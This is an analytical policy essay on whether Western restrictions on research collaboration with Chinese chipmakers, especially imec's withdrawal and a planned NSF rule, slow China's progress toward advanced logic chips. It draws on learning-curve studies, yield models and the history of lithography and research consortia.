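# Whether restricting research collaboration slows China's progress toward advanced logic chips

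## Research consortia, process nodes and what has been closed to China

Since about 2019, Western governments and research institutes have cut back joint research on chip manufacturing with Chinese companies and universities. The best known of these institutes is imec, in Leuven, Belgium, where the world's largest chipmakers work together on manufacturing technology they expect to need years later. In the same period, the United States and its allies stopped selling China the most capable chipmaking machines. Analysts disagree about whether the loss of research ties has, on its own, slowed China's progress toward the most advanced logic chips. Because both kinds of restriction arrived together, their effects on China's progress are hard to separate.

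### Nodes and their names

Logic chips process data, while memory chips store it. Factories make both by building up patterned layers on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cutting it into chips. Engineers call each generation of the manufacturing process for logic chips a node and give it a name such as "7nm" or "5nm", with smaller numbers for later generations (a nanometre, or nm, is a billionth of a metre).

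Until the 1990s, the number in a process name was close to the length of the transistor's gate, the part that switches the current on and off. Since then companies have chosen the numbers as labels. On N7, the process that the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC sells as 7nm, neighbouring gates sit more than 50nm apart and the finest metal wires repeat every 40nm. Names are not comparable between companies either. Intel's 10nm process packed about as many transistors into a square millimetre as N7 did, and in 2021 Intel renamed an improved version of it "Intel 7". SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, calls its most advanced processes N+1, N+2 and N+3, which do not include a dimension.

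Transistor density is the better measure. A 7nm-class process packs transistors about as tightly as N7 or its close relative N6. Density still leaves out a lot, since two processes can have the same density while one produces twice as many working chips per wafer.

Advanced logic matters for AI because each new node lets designers fit more arithmetic units on a chip and run them on less electricity. The cost of training and running large models depends on both.

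### Printing the pattern

Chipmakers print their patterns by lithography. A machine projects light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, the photoresist, and later steps etch the pattern into the layer below. A short formula gives the finest set of repeating lines the machine can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from the center of one line to the center of the next. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k₁, which cannot fall below 0.25, is a factor for the quality of the whole process.

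The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193nm light and a numerical aperture of 1.35. These limit the half-pitch, which is half the distance at which printed lines repeat, to about 36nm in theory and nearer 40nm in practice, so a single exposure can print lines that repeat about every 80nm. Standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5nm light and a numerical aperture of 0.33, which lowers the half-pitch limit to about 10nm in theory and 13nm in practice. Air absorbs EUV light, so the exposure has to happen in a vacuum. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, and China cannot buy them.

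The wires in TSMC's N7 process repeat every 40nm, half the smallest spacing that one DUV exposure can print. Chipmakers get around this limit with multi-patterning, which builds one fine pattern out of several coarser steps. One method splits the pattern between two masks and exposes the wafer twice, with the second exposure slightly shifted, so any alignment error between the two ends up in the chip. Another prints coarse lines, coats their sides with a thin film, and removes the original lines, leaving two thin lines for each coarse one. Repeating the process gives four. TSMC made its first N7 chips by multi-patterning with DUV machines alone, and introduced EUV later. A 7nm-class chip can therefore be made without EUV, but this requires many more deposition and etching steps, each of which takes time and can go wrong.

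Those chances of error matter because the process is so long. Modern chip production takes more than 1,000 steps, according to *Belgium is not just chocolate and beer it's also semiconductors*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank. If each of 1,000 steps ruined one chip in a thousand, the yield, or share of chips that work at the end, would be only 37%. If each step ruined one in ten thousand, the yield would be 90%. Engineers call making all the steps function together on one wafer process integration. It is slow because a heat treatment that improves one layer may damage another finished fifty steps earlier. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, the judgement people pick up by doing the work or standing next to someone who does it, and cannot easily write down.

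### How a research consortium works

Chipmakers have shared the early part of this effort for decades. In a research consortium, companies jointly fund, staff and use research done before each develops its own product or process, which the industry calls precompetitive research. CEA-Leti in France and the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York State also do this work, but the leading manufacturers meet at imec.

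The regional government of Flanders founded imec in 1984. Belgium has no large chipmaker, and Wessner and Howell consider this an advantage in *Imec*, an October 2024 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), because competitors trust an institute that has no national champion to favour. Companies supply about three quarters of its income and public bodies the rest. In CSIS's *Understanding imec* (2024), the transcript of a public interview, Luc Van den hove, then imec's chief executive, listed Intel, TSMC, Samsung and Micron among its partners and said most of its big partners had worked with it for more than twenty years. Makers of machines and materials also take part, as do firms that design chips but own no factory. ASML installs the first machine of each new generation at imec, and imec's researchers then develop the process around it, including the photoresists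 that suppliers must have ready before mass production can start.

*IP Models to Orchestrate Innovation Ecosystems* (Leten, Vanhaverbeke and colleagues, 2013), a case study that two imec managers co-wrote, gives the fullest account of the rules. It divides imec's work by its distance from the market. Basic research, mostly with universities, runs 8 to 15 years ahead of any product, and the joint industry programmes run 3 to 8 years ahead. Imec works with one company at a time on projects 2 to 3 years ahead. Bloomberg's *The U.S.-China Tech Conflict Front Line Goes Through Belgium* (July 2021) gives the same lead in terms of nodes. The most advanced chips on sale were then 5nm, and engineers on imec's pilot line, a small experimental factory, were working on 2nm and below.

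Partner companies send their own engineers, whom imec calls industrial residents, to Leuven. They work with imec's researchers in the cleanroom, in teams that each take one part of a programme and meet every week or two. In a programme on stacking chips in three dimensions, which had 34 corporate partners, Leten and colleagues found that 69% of the team were on imec's payroll, 24% were industrial residents and 7% were doctoral students. Van den hove recalls in an interview published by imec that the Dutch electronics company Philips assigned a hundred employees to the cleanroom when it joined, and that the deal became the model for later core partners. Wessner and Howell value the residents for the tacit knowledge of real production they bring. Partner companies presumably gain knowledge too, since an engineer who has spent two years on a pilot line goes home knowing which approaches failed,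 and journals seldom report failures.

A company that joins an imec programme pays an entrance fee and a yearly fee, and gets a licence to the earlier imec knowledge that the programme builds on. Ownership of new results depends on who did the work. If imec's staff invent something alone, imec owns it and the partners may use it under licence. If they invent it with a partner's residents, imec and that partner both own it and each can use it freely. Other partners' access depends on their contracts. Chipmakers see the manufacturing results, while an equipment supplier sees mainly the results that concern its own machine. Partners can also keep details from their competitors. In a programme on insulating materials, all the partners learned how such materials behave in general, but only the company that owned a given material learned how well it performed. A partner can pay extra to commission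 separate work and own the results outright. A licence cannot pass to an outsider without the consent of imec and the partners who contributed, and imec rarely licenses its important background technology outside the programmes.

Imec's members move the technology to the next node together, and each then fits it into its own process, according to a trade publication's account of a talk by Van den hove (3D InCites, 2024). Membership never supplied a ready-made process, so a Chinese member would still have had to do its own process integration and raise its own yield. Imec also signs a separate contract with each company for each programme, whereas the former American consortium Sematech required members to join everything. Imec can therefore shut a company out of its leading-edge work and keep it as a customer elsewhere, so "cutting ties" may mean either that or a complete break.

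### What closed, and when

Chinese companies were welcome for most of the 2010s. In 2015 imec joined SMIC, Huawei (a Chinese telecoms and chip-design company) and the American chip designer Qualcomm in a research venture, as Perez reported at the time in *Chinese firms SMIC and Huawei partner with Qualcomm, Imec*. In October 2018 the Chinese premier, Li Keqiang, visited Leuven and spoke about prospects for business.

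In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of organisations that may receive controlled goods and technology only under licence. It added SMIC in December 2020 and said it would normally refuse licences for anything needed specifically to make chips at 10nm or below. Neither listing banned joint research itself. Hu Dingkun (2026) emphasises this in *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, and points out that American export rules exempt published basic research. He is correct about university science, but the exemption does not help a company that wants to join a consortium. It covers results that researchers intend to publish, and much of what imec's partners pay for is knowledge that stays among them.

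American law affected imec mostly indirectly, through its partners. The CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States, allows the Commerce Department to reclaim a company's whole award if the company knowingly does joint research with a "foreign entity of concern" on technology that raises national security concerns. Organisations on the Entity List count as such entities. The condition doesn't bind imec itself, but four of the institute's partners, Intel, TSMC, Samsung and Micron, won awards in 2024. A joint research programme that included SMIC and any of these companies would have put that company's subsidy at risk.

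In the CSIS interview of 19 March 2024, Van den hove said imec had "drastically reduced" its work with China and aligned itself fully with US export rules. He said the move was voluntary, since European rules were somewhat more tolerant. Politico soon reported a drastic cut as well. Van Gerven's *Imec is backing off from China* attributes that wording to the Flemish Economy Ministry, while Techzine's *Imec forced to cut ties with China* attributes it to imec. The difference matters little because Van den hove, imec's chief executive, had already used the phrase in public. After May 2024, when imec secured a €2.5 billion package for a new pilot line, he told visiting journalists, including CEPA's, that only "non-critical" Chinese projects remained and that imec was "winding them down at a very high speed". The Flemish government has also barred new projects with seven Chinese universities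 that have close ties to the defence industry, as Belga News Agency's *Flanders bans collaborations with Chinese 'Seven Sons of National Defence' universities* reported.

None of this dates the closing of imec's leading-edge programmes to Chinese firms, the event that matters most for advanced logic, and imec does not seem to have announced it. In July 2021 Van den hove told Bloomberg that imec had fewer than five people in China, did no research there and strictly followed export rules, including American ones. Asked in March 2024 whether imec had members from China, he replied that it had five or ten years earlier, which points to 2014 to 2019. Together these statements suggest that the programmes most likely closed to Huawei and SMIC between May 2019 and mid-2021. This estimate is uncertain because it rests mainly on imec's promise to follow American rules. Imec could have hosted Chinese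 companies' engineers in Leuven while doing no research in China. The 2024 cuts seem to have ended what remained.

It is also uncertain how deeply Chinese firms were ever involved in joint research programmes. Wessner and Howell name Samsung, Intel, Infineon, Philips and STMicroelectronics as the founding core partners of the 2003 programme on chips below 45nm. If SMIC never belonged to the core programmes, it lost less from exclusion than the headlines suggest. Joint programmes run three to eight years ahead of the market, so a programme that closed in 2020 would have contributed to production between roughly 2023 and 2028. Chips that SMIC sold in 2021 or 2022 are therefore almost no evidence of whether exclusion slowed its progress.

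Universities came under pressure later. As recently as September 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* listed research and development, and training for Chinese staff, among the parts of the chip supply chain that remained open to China. On 8 July 2026 the US National Science Foundation, a main funder of basic research at American universities, announced in a letter to researchers, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, that it would forbid the use of its money for research with organisations on US restricted-party lists or with their employees. The senior researchers on a grant may not work with such organisations on the funded project. While the grant lasts, they also may not hold a post at one or take research money from one for any project.

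NSF plans to introduce the rule in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, along with its revised grant guidance. The University of Kentucky still called the policy "anticipated" in a reminder to its researchers some time after early August. The rule's scope depends largely on the word "collaboration", which NSF has not defined. Steptoe, a law firm, warns universities in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) that the term may cover joint papers, visiting scholars and shared data.

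The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reminds its staff that several departments drew up the lists under different laws and for different purposes. Hu's complaint that NSF is stretching them therefore has some basis, though a funder is free to attach its own conditions. One list is the Pentagon's register of foreign institutions that it accuses of "problematic activities". On 23 July 2026 the Pentagon published a new version with 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese, and added Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026). China's commerce ministry objected that Washington was overstretching the idea of national security. The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, proposed in the Senate, would extend a similar ban to all federally funded research.

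The NSF rule and imec's withdrawal restrict different kinds of knowledge. University groups mostly study materials, devices and physics, and publish what they find. A pilot line develops working process steps and trains people to run them. The NSF rule is too new to have affected any chip now in production.

### Three kinds of restriction

Commentary often runs these measures together with the export bans on machines. They work through different channels.

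| Restriction on | What China loses | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research ties | Joint programmes, shared unpublished results, places for visiting engineers | Entity listings, where unpublished controlled technology is involved; CHIPS Act conditions; imec's voluntary withdrawal; the planned NSF rule |
| Equipment | Lithography and other machines, spare parts, design software | No Dutch licences for EUV machines; US controls of October 2022, tightened in 2023 and 2024; matching Dutch and Japanese controls |
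| Services by individuals | Installation, repair, tuning and advice on site | The US rule of October 2022 that requires American citizens and residents to get a licence before they support advanced chip production in China |

In practice, providing a service and sharing knowledge overlap. An American engineer who tunes an etching machine at a Chinese plant is providing a service, but the plant's staff also learn by watching. A single Entity Listing can cut a company off from machines, software and research partners on the same day, so a slowdown after December 2020 does not show which of these losses caused it.

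The equipment ban also changes how much exclusion from research matters. A company without EUV machines has little use for imec's knowledge of how to run them, so exclusion from that part of imec's work adds little to the harm the ban had already done. Exclusion from other parts may matter more because of the ban. A chipmaker that has to make finer patterns with DUV machines needs good etching, deposition and process control more than a rival that can buy EUV machines, so it would benefit more from help in those areas.

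### Slower than what, and by which measure

Anyone who claims that exclusion slows China is comparing what has happened with what would have happened without the restriction. The right comparison is a world that keeps the rules on equipment and services exactly as they are and restores only the research ties of about 2018, with SMIC's engineers eligible for programmes in Leuven and American professors free to work with listed universities. A comparison with a world without any restrictions would attribute the effects of the equipment bans to the research cut-off. Nobody can observe what would have happened with only the research ties restored, so any estimate has to come from indirect evidence, such as what happened in other fields when governments cut research ties and left equipment alone.

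Any estimate of what would have happened without the restrictions must also account for how China would have behaved. In 2014, five years before Huawei's listing, Beijing adopted a national plan to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some of China's spending on self-reliance since 2019 may therefore be a reaction to exclusion, but not all of it is.

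"Progress" can mean at least four things:

- **First production:** the date on which a company sells a chip made on a new node.
- **Yield:** the share of chips on the wafer that work.
- **Volume:** how many wafers or working chips the company turns out in a month.
- **Cost:** what each working chip costs to make.

A lower yield makes each working chip cost more, because the cost of the processed wafer is divided among fewer working chips. Suppose a finished wafer costs $10,000 and holds 60 large processors. At a yield of 60%, each working processor costs about $280. At 20%, it costs about $830, and the factory needs three times as many wafers and three times as much machine time for the same output.

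A government willing to pay can reach first production early and accept a poor yield for years. First production is also the only one of the four that outsiders can check, by buying the product and cutting the chip open. Chipmakers guard their yields and costs, and estimates of SMIC's come mostly from analysts and unnamed sources. Evidence of first production is therefore the easiest to get, but it is the least informative about the skills a consortium teaches, because those show up mainly in yield.

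## Why exclusion might slow China

The argument that exclusion slows China is mostly about skill. A company can buy machines and read journals and still lack knowledge that engineers get only by working with people who have it. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Making advanced chips depends on tacit knowledge.
2. Research consortia pass some of this knowledge to their members.
3. China cannot quickly replace what its engineers would have learned there.
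4. Closing the consortia to Chinese companies therefore delays China.

Few people make this whole argument, but Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues come closest in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2026). These economists reviewed the industry's history and found no country outside the United States that had built a semiconductor industry "without substantial foreign technology". They count research collaboration among the ways to acquire that technology, along with foreign investment and licensing. China used much the same policies as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and they think its poorer access to foreign technology explains why it has struggled to reach the frontier. They add that companies can share knowledge across borders but can also withhold it from particular countries.

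Other sources make parts of this argument. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Khan (2021) gives "the clustering of know-how" as one reason so few companies can work profitably at the frontier. CEPA reports that governments fear imec's knowledge "ending up in the wrong hands". Techzine judged in 2024 that further Chinese progress would be "a lot harder" without imec's help.

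Analysts who want tighter restrictions usually give priority to controls on chipmaking equipment. In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) called these controls "the single most decisive leverage point" against China. McGuire, who had worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, was also worried about know-how, mainly the kind that comes with servicing equipment. Staff from allied equipment companies still worked inside advanced Chinese factories, including SMIC's, and McGuire said this helped China maintain and upgrade them. Khan also recommends equipment controls above all, and names licensing, investment and mergers as the routes by which technology leaks. Both think know-how matters, but neither bases the case for restrictions on closing research consortia.

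### Knowledge that is hard to write down

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who started *The Tacit Dimension* from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". In a paper for physicists, he explained that this is because people doing something skilful rely on many small details while attending to the whole, and a detail loses its meaning once they concentrate on it alone. A process engineer might glance at a map of failed chips and suspect a worn part in an etching machine, but be unable to list the clues.

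The sociologist Harry Collins tested the idea in *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed laboratories trying to build the same device, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had operated the first one in early 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The hard part was passing an even electrical discharge through the gas without it collapsing into an arc. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Even so, laboratories got a laser to work only after contact with people who had built one.

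*Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, an interview in Physics Today, gives an example of what the written instructions lacked. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding a big capacitor close to the laser's top electrode. Someone with only the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, but the wire up to the electrode would be too long, and its inductance would stop the laser from working.

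The same example shows a weakness in the argument about China. Collins can explain the problem of the wire in two sentences, so one telephone call could have passed it on. Chip engineers must also know some things that nobody has written down but somebody could. A company can get such knowledge by hiring one person who has it, or by trial and error. Skill in Polanyi's sense takes longer to acquire, because the learner has to practise. The more chipmaking depends on practised skill, the longer exclusion should delay China.

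Chip factories provide closer evidence. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, studied how chipmakers move a new process from the factory that developed it to the one that will produce in volume. Conditions for passing on knowledge are very favorable in these transfers, because one company owns both sites and wants the transfer to succeed. One company, given the pseudonym Multiplex Electronics, compiled a large binder of specifications with a section on patterns of failure, but still brought production staff to the development site for six months to a year. It also set up a transfer team of 20 to 30 people, ran more than 200 test wafers partly through both factories, and insisted on the same machines at each. Its goal was for the second factory's yield to come within 1% of the first's.

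A company probably wouldn't go to this expense if the binder were enough. Appleyard and colleagues call the knowledge involved "highly tacit", which they attribute to a gap in the science that often leaves engineers unable to predict how a process will perform without extensive experiments. Such gaps can close, as in the American chemical industry, which relied heavily on pilot plants between 1920 and 1960 but less so after computer simulation developed. In the chip industry of the 1990s, however, pilot plants were becoming more important because processes were growing more complex. That evidence is now thirty years old. Chipmakers simulate far more today, but their processes have also grown from hundreds of steps to more than a thousand.

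### What members take home

Imec does not give its members a finished process, so the argument depends on smaller things they learn in its programmes. Knowledge of what failed is probably the most valuable. Appleyard and colleagues found that process documents often described only the recipe that engineers had adopted. Details of failed experiments were frequently only in one engineer's lab book or memory, so that engineer had to be present when the process was transferred. Engineers who visit imec take this kind of knowledge home.

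Members also find out early how new materials and machines behave. According to Wessner and Howell, partners can supply imec with equipment and materials for free, and other partners then test them during their own research. A new photoresist may work well in its maker's laboratory but leave residue on a wafer that has gone through another company's etching machine. A chipmaker in the programme can discover this years before it has to place an order.

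Some of the most difficult problems come from combining manufacturing steps. Engineers group these steps into modules, such as etching or depositing metal, and even a familiar module can give unexpected results in a new process. One factory manager told Appleyard and colleagues that every new module "will have at least one major problem to solve". A pilot line that runs whole sequences of steps reveals some of these problems early, including settings that work well separately but badly together.

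Member companies also benefit from the experience their visiting engineers gain at imec. Twice a year, university professors and researchers from imec's core partners review every project and suggest changes, so each partner's researchers hear how experts from rival companies judge a problem. Wessner and Howell add that the young engineers whom companies send to Leuven are likely to rise within those companies.

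Much of this knowledge is secret rather than tacit. Imec's partners could easily write down a list of failed materials, but their contracts restrict who may see it. An excluded Chinese company misses out on both the secrets and the skills. Exclusion protects the secrets less well, though, because a company can learn them from a stolen file but would gain little skill that way.

It is less clear how much of the skill engineers can still use after they return home. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that part of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the place where they develop it, and that a company effectively loses that part when it moves the process to another factory. New processes did better when the development and production sites were close together and had the same equipment. Leuven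 is a long way from SMIC's factories in Shanghai, and SMIC could not copy imec's pilot line without EUV machines. So the evidence that tacit knowledge matters is also evidence that a distant consortium can pass on only some of it.

### From know-how to working chips

In a chip factory, skill pays off mainly as fewer defects. The simplest model of yield assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random and independently of one another. If a chip has an area of A square centimetres and the process leaves D fatal defects per square centimetre, the average chip has A × D defects. The share of chips with no defect at all, which is the yield Y, is then

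Y = exp(−A × D)

The table applies the formula to a chip of 1.4 cm² and to a large processor of 6 cm².

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1.4 cm² chip | Yield of a 6 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 55% |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates of any company's yield. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched than the formula predicts, and chipmakers use more elaborate versions of it. For scale, in the 1990s Multiplex Electronics wanted to reach a defect density of 0.2 before it released a process to volume production.

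A process with 0.5 defects per cm² is tolerable for a small phone processor but close to useless for a large processor. Cutting the defect rate to 0.1 per cm² lets the same wafers and machines produce three quarters more working small chips, or eleven times as many large ones. Any delay in learning to reduce defects therefore most hurts production of large processors, including those for AI.

The earlier illustration of 1,000 steps in a row also shows why the last improvements are so hard to find. A standard wafer has an area of about 700 cm². If 1,000 steps contributed equally to a density of 0.1 defects per cm², each step would leave a fatal defect on only about one wafer in fourteen. An engineer would have to examine dozens of wafers to see the fault more than a few times, and then work out which step had caused it. Someone who has seen the same fault elsewhere can save weeks of this work.

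Yield has long been the largest factor in the cost of a new chip. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) cites an OECD estimate that yield factors accounted for roughly 80% of the cost of making one type of memory chip in 1982. According to the paper, as much as 90% of output can be faulty early in a product's life, and experience can reduce this to under 10%.

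### How fast chipmakers learn, and from whom

Irwin and Klenow also measured the learning itself. They used quarterly prices and shipments for 32 makers of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, from 1974 to 1992. The companies' costs were not available, so they worked them out from prices and market shares, with assumptions about how the companies competed and how strongly demand responded to price. On average, a company's costs fell by about 20% each time its experience doubled. They defined experience as

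E = own output + α × output of other domestic firms + γ × output of foreign firms

with every output counted from the start of that generation of chip. The weights α and γ averaged 0.28 and 0.32. A company therefore learned about three times as much from a chip of its own as from a rival's chip, and it made no clear difference whether the rival was at home or abroad. Since a company's rivals together usually made more than three times as many chips as it did, they contributed more to its experience than its own production.

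Suppose a small producer's foreign rivals have made ten chips for each one of its own, and each foreign chip adds 0.3 times as much to the producer's experience as a chip it makes itself. The producer has 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 units of experience if knowledge flows from its rivals, and 1 unit if that flow stops. Without the flow, it misses two doublings of experience, each of which would cut its costs by 20%, so its chips cost about 56% more. Exclusion from research consortia would raise costs by less than this, because it closes only one of the channels through which knowledge travels.

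Irwin and Klenow could not identify those channels. They found no clear sign that partners in joint production ventures learned more from each other than unconnected companies did, although their estimates were imprecise. This may weaken the argument for exclusion, because if knowledge moves mainly through suppliers, customers and people who change jobs, most of it may keep moving after a consortium closes. However, the finding concerns joint production, so it is weak evidence about a research programme designed to share results.

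Goldberg and colleagues studied contract chipmakers, whose business is closer to SMIC's, using data from 2004 to 2019. They estimated a learning rate of about 22% and again found strong learning across borders. When they left the foreign contribution out of their model, companies appeared to learn much less. They suspect that customers and suppliers who deal with factories in several countries carry much of the knowledge, and list research collaboration and the hiring of foreign engineers as other likely sources. Most of these channels to China were still open when their data end in 2019, so their estimates indicate what Chinese companies stood to lose but not how much they have lost since.

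A delay lasts longer if experience carries over from one chip generation to the next. Irwin and Klenow found substantial carryover in only two of seven generations of memory chips. Seven companies entered the DRAM market with the 64K generation, without experience of the earlier ones, while five others left. If logic chips work the same way, a country that falls behind on one node can start the next almost level with its competitors.

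Two other studies suggest that lost time may be harder to make up in logic. Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning-by-Doing*, found that chipmakers were more likely to adopt a new process if they had produced with the one immediately before it. Experience with older processes had no such effect. In Goldberg and colleagues' data, work on one technology also helped a contract chipmaker with its others. A chipmaker that is late with one node may therefore be late with the next.

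Hatch and Mowery found that companies learn because engineers run experiments and hunt for the causes of defects, not automatically as output grows. A well-funded Chinese chipmaker could therefore make up some of what it loses through exclusion by assigning more engineers to the problem. However, a new process draws scarce engineers away from older ones, which then improve more slowly.

### Research that comes years before production

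Timing is the main difficulty for the argument that exclusion slows China. Imec's joint programmes run years ahead of the market, whereas a chipmaker raises its yield in its own factory, on its own machines and with its own products. On this view, a company that never joined those programmes misses an early look at future technology but still learns what matters most in its own factory.

Defenders of the argument can reply that early research reduces how many combinations a factory has to try. If a new process leaves ten choices open, each with three plausible options, there are 59,049 combinations. If consortium research has already ruled out one option for every choice, 1,024 remain. Theory and experience let engineers skip most combinations anyway, but each bad option they can rule out in advance saves wafers and time.

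A second company in the study by Appleyard and colleagues, given the pseudonym Supreme Technologies, fell behind schedule because too much of its new memory process was untested. About 90% of the steps were new, compared with the usual 50 to 55%. The company planned to have the process running in its development factory within two years, but it had to reorganise the team after eighteen months and needed another eighteen to finish. Managers later said they should have tried some of the new steps on an existing product first. A consortium similarly lets its members gain experience with new steps before any product depends on them.

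A good start also gives a factory a lasting advantage. In the same study, factories that began a process with many defects found it very hard to catch up with those that began with few, and the handicap was greatest for the most advanced processes. Appleyard and colleagues expected this, since new know-how takes time to spread through journals and through engineers who change jobs. For one generation of DRAM, they estimated that a poor start could add almost $14 to the cost of a chip that would otherwise cost about $15. The cost differences narrowed but had not vanished after three years.

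Suppose, as a made-up example, that a factory halves its defects every six months and needs to get down to 0.5 per cm². This would take a year from a starting level of 2 per cm², but six months from 1. If exclusion denied the factory advice that would have halved its starting level, it would still reach the target, but six months later. The delay would be longer if exclusion also slowed the rate of improvement.

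The evidence for this reply shows that a good start helps, but none of these studies compares members of a consortium with outsiders. The development factories that Appleyard and colleagues visited belonged to the chipmakers themselves and were preparing the next process for production, which is far closer to the market than most of imec's joint work. It is reasonable to infer that imec's programmes give members a better start, but none of these studies measured it.

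The reply is weaker still because SMIC is a follower. TSMC was selling 7nm chips before SMIC did, and anyone could cut one open to see which structures and materials had succeeded. A follower needs less help choosing among options, so it loses less when consortia exclude it. The finished chip does not reveal the settings and order of steps that gave TSMC a good yield, but SMIC would not have learned those at imec either, because they are part of TSMC's own process.

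### Whether China could build a substitute

The argument also requires that China cannot soon replace what it has lost. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Van den hove said in 2024 that imec had invested more than $5 billion in its pilot line, and Wessner and Howell put imec's total revenue for 2023 at €941 million. Khan wrote in 2021 that China was already giving its chip industry about $15 billion a year in subsidies.

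Exclusion would make it much harder for Chinese chipmakers to find experienced partners. Imec's members include companies that run the world's most advanced factories, and its pilot line uses ASML's newest EUV equipment. An all-Chinese consortium could pool the experience of SMIC, Huawei and local equipment makers, but none of them has mass-produced chips at the frontier, so they would have to discover for themselves many of the approaches that leading chipmakers already know don't work.

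Chinese companies can try to hire people with the missing experience, and they have recruited some, including former ASML engineers. Appleyard and colleagues wrote that recruiting a rival's most skilled process engineers might be necessary to copy its process but was "not sufficient", because much of the skill lies in how an organisation coordinates its work. The same applies to consortia, so a few engineers who return from Leuven cannot rebuild imec's working habits or supplier network in China.

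The history in Goldberg and colleagues also suggests that China would find it hard to build a substitute without foreign help. Taiwan's government set up a public pilot plant in the 1970s, much as China might do, but it worked with the American company RCA. The technology later passed to private companies, including TSMC. South Korea's three large electronics groups formed 22 technology alliances with foreign companies between 1983 and 1985. Japan's trade ministry decided which companies could license foreign technology and bargained over the terms.

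This history doesn't show how much research ties matter on their own, though. The three countries were American allies that received foreign technology through several channels, including licences, training and business partnerships, and all three had both the machines and the research ties. China, for its part, has not been cut off for most of the period. It sought joint ventures with foreign chip companies from the 1980s onwards, and Goldberg and colleagues report an explanation for their poor results that is unrelated to consortia: until the 2010s, China's home market was too small to give it much bargaining power. They regard its efforts since 2014 as more promising.

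Chinese engineers keep what they learned before they were excluded, so the loss would build up slowly, as results from programmes that Chinese companies could not join reached production elsewhere. If the argument is right, the first effects should be lower yields and higher costs in the second half of the 2020s, though SMIC could still announce new processes on time.

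## Why exclusion might fail or backfire

Peter Wennink, who ran ASML until 2024, warned repeatedly that attempts to hold back Chinese technology could backfire. According to Techzine, he argued that restrictions give China a reason to develop chips without Western equipment or expertise. Wennink had a commercial interest because ASML sells machines to China, but people outside the equipment industry also support the idea.

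In April 2018 the United States restricted sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. Speeches by Xi Jinping and others presented the episode as a turning point that justified "self-reliance" in technology, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study from late 2024. In May 2018 Pony Ma, chairman of the internet company Tencent, said that without microchips and operating systems "we can't compete competently". In December 2026 the state newspaper Global Times ran a piece by Chen (2026), *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'*, under a headline that ended "restrictions only lead to stronger China".

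The fullest Western version of this argument is CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026), by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell (the last two also wrote the CSIS study of imec). They accept that equipment controls have, for now, largely kept China from producing chips more advanced than 7nm. But they think the controls' main effect has been to get Chinese companies to use Chinese machines and chips, which decades of government pressure had failed to do, so any Western advantage may be short-lived. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (September 2026), Wessner still held that controls can delay China, but not that they can secure lasting American leadership.

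Some people who doubt that exclusion works claim only that China replaces what it has lost, so exclusion causes no lasting delay. Others claim that exclusion makes China work so much harder on chips that it ends up ahead of where it would have been. The second claim needs much more evidence, because the extra effort has to more than make up for the lost help.

### Replacing the consortium at home

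Exclusion might fail because SMIC could test new materials and machines with Huawei, Chinese toolmakers and state laboratories instead of with partners in Leuven. Each partner would work on part of the problem, and SMIC would use the results in its factories.

A Chinese network would have one advantage over imec. Its members would experiment on the DUV machines and Chinese tools that SMIC uses, so more of what they learned would apply in SMIC's factories.

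Huawei is the most likely centre of such a network. The policy journal American Affairs describes about 2,000 companies around it, across the whole chip supply chain, and about thirty organisations working on advanced lithography. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants the network to reach roughly 70% self-sufficiency by 2028. Local governments are also involved. Zhejiang Province announced in January 2026 that it wanted homegrown chips and equipment at 7nm to 3nm within five years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built a prototype EUV machine.

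These counts of participants and statements of intent reveal little about how much the companies share. Huawei also lacks imec's neutrality. It designs chips, sells phones and invests in toolmaking, so many members of its network have reason to be careful around it. According to American Affairs, a key challenge for Beijing is to support the wider industry while leaving Huawei enough room to lead. Outsiders cannot easily check how well this works, because Huawei does not publish results for its equipment subsidiaries and keeps its network of chip factories secret.

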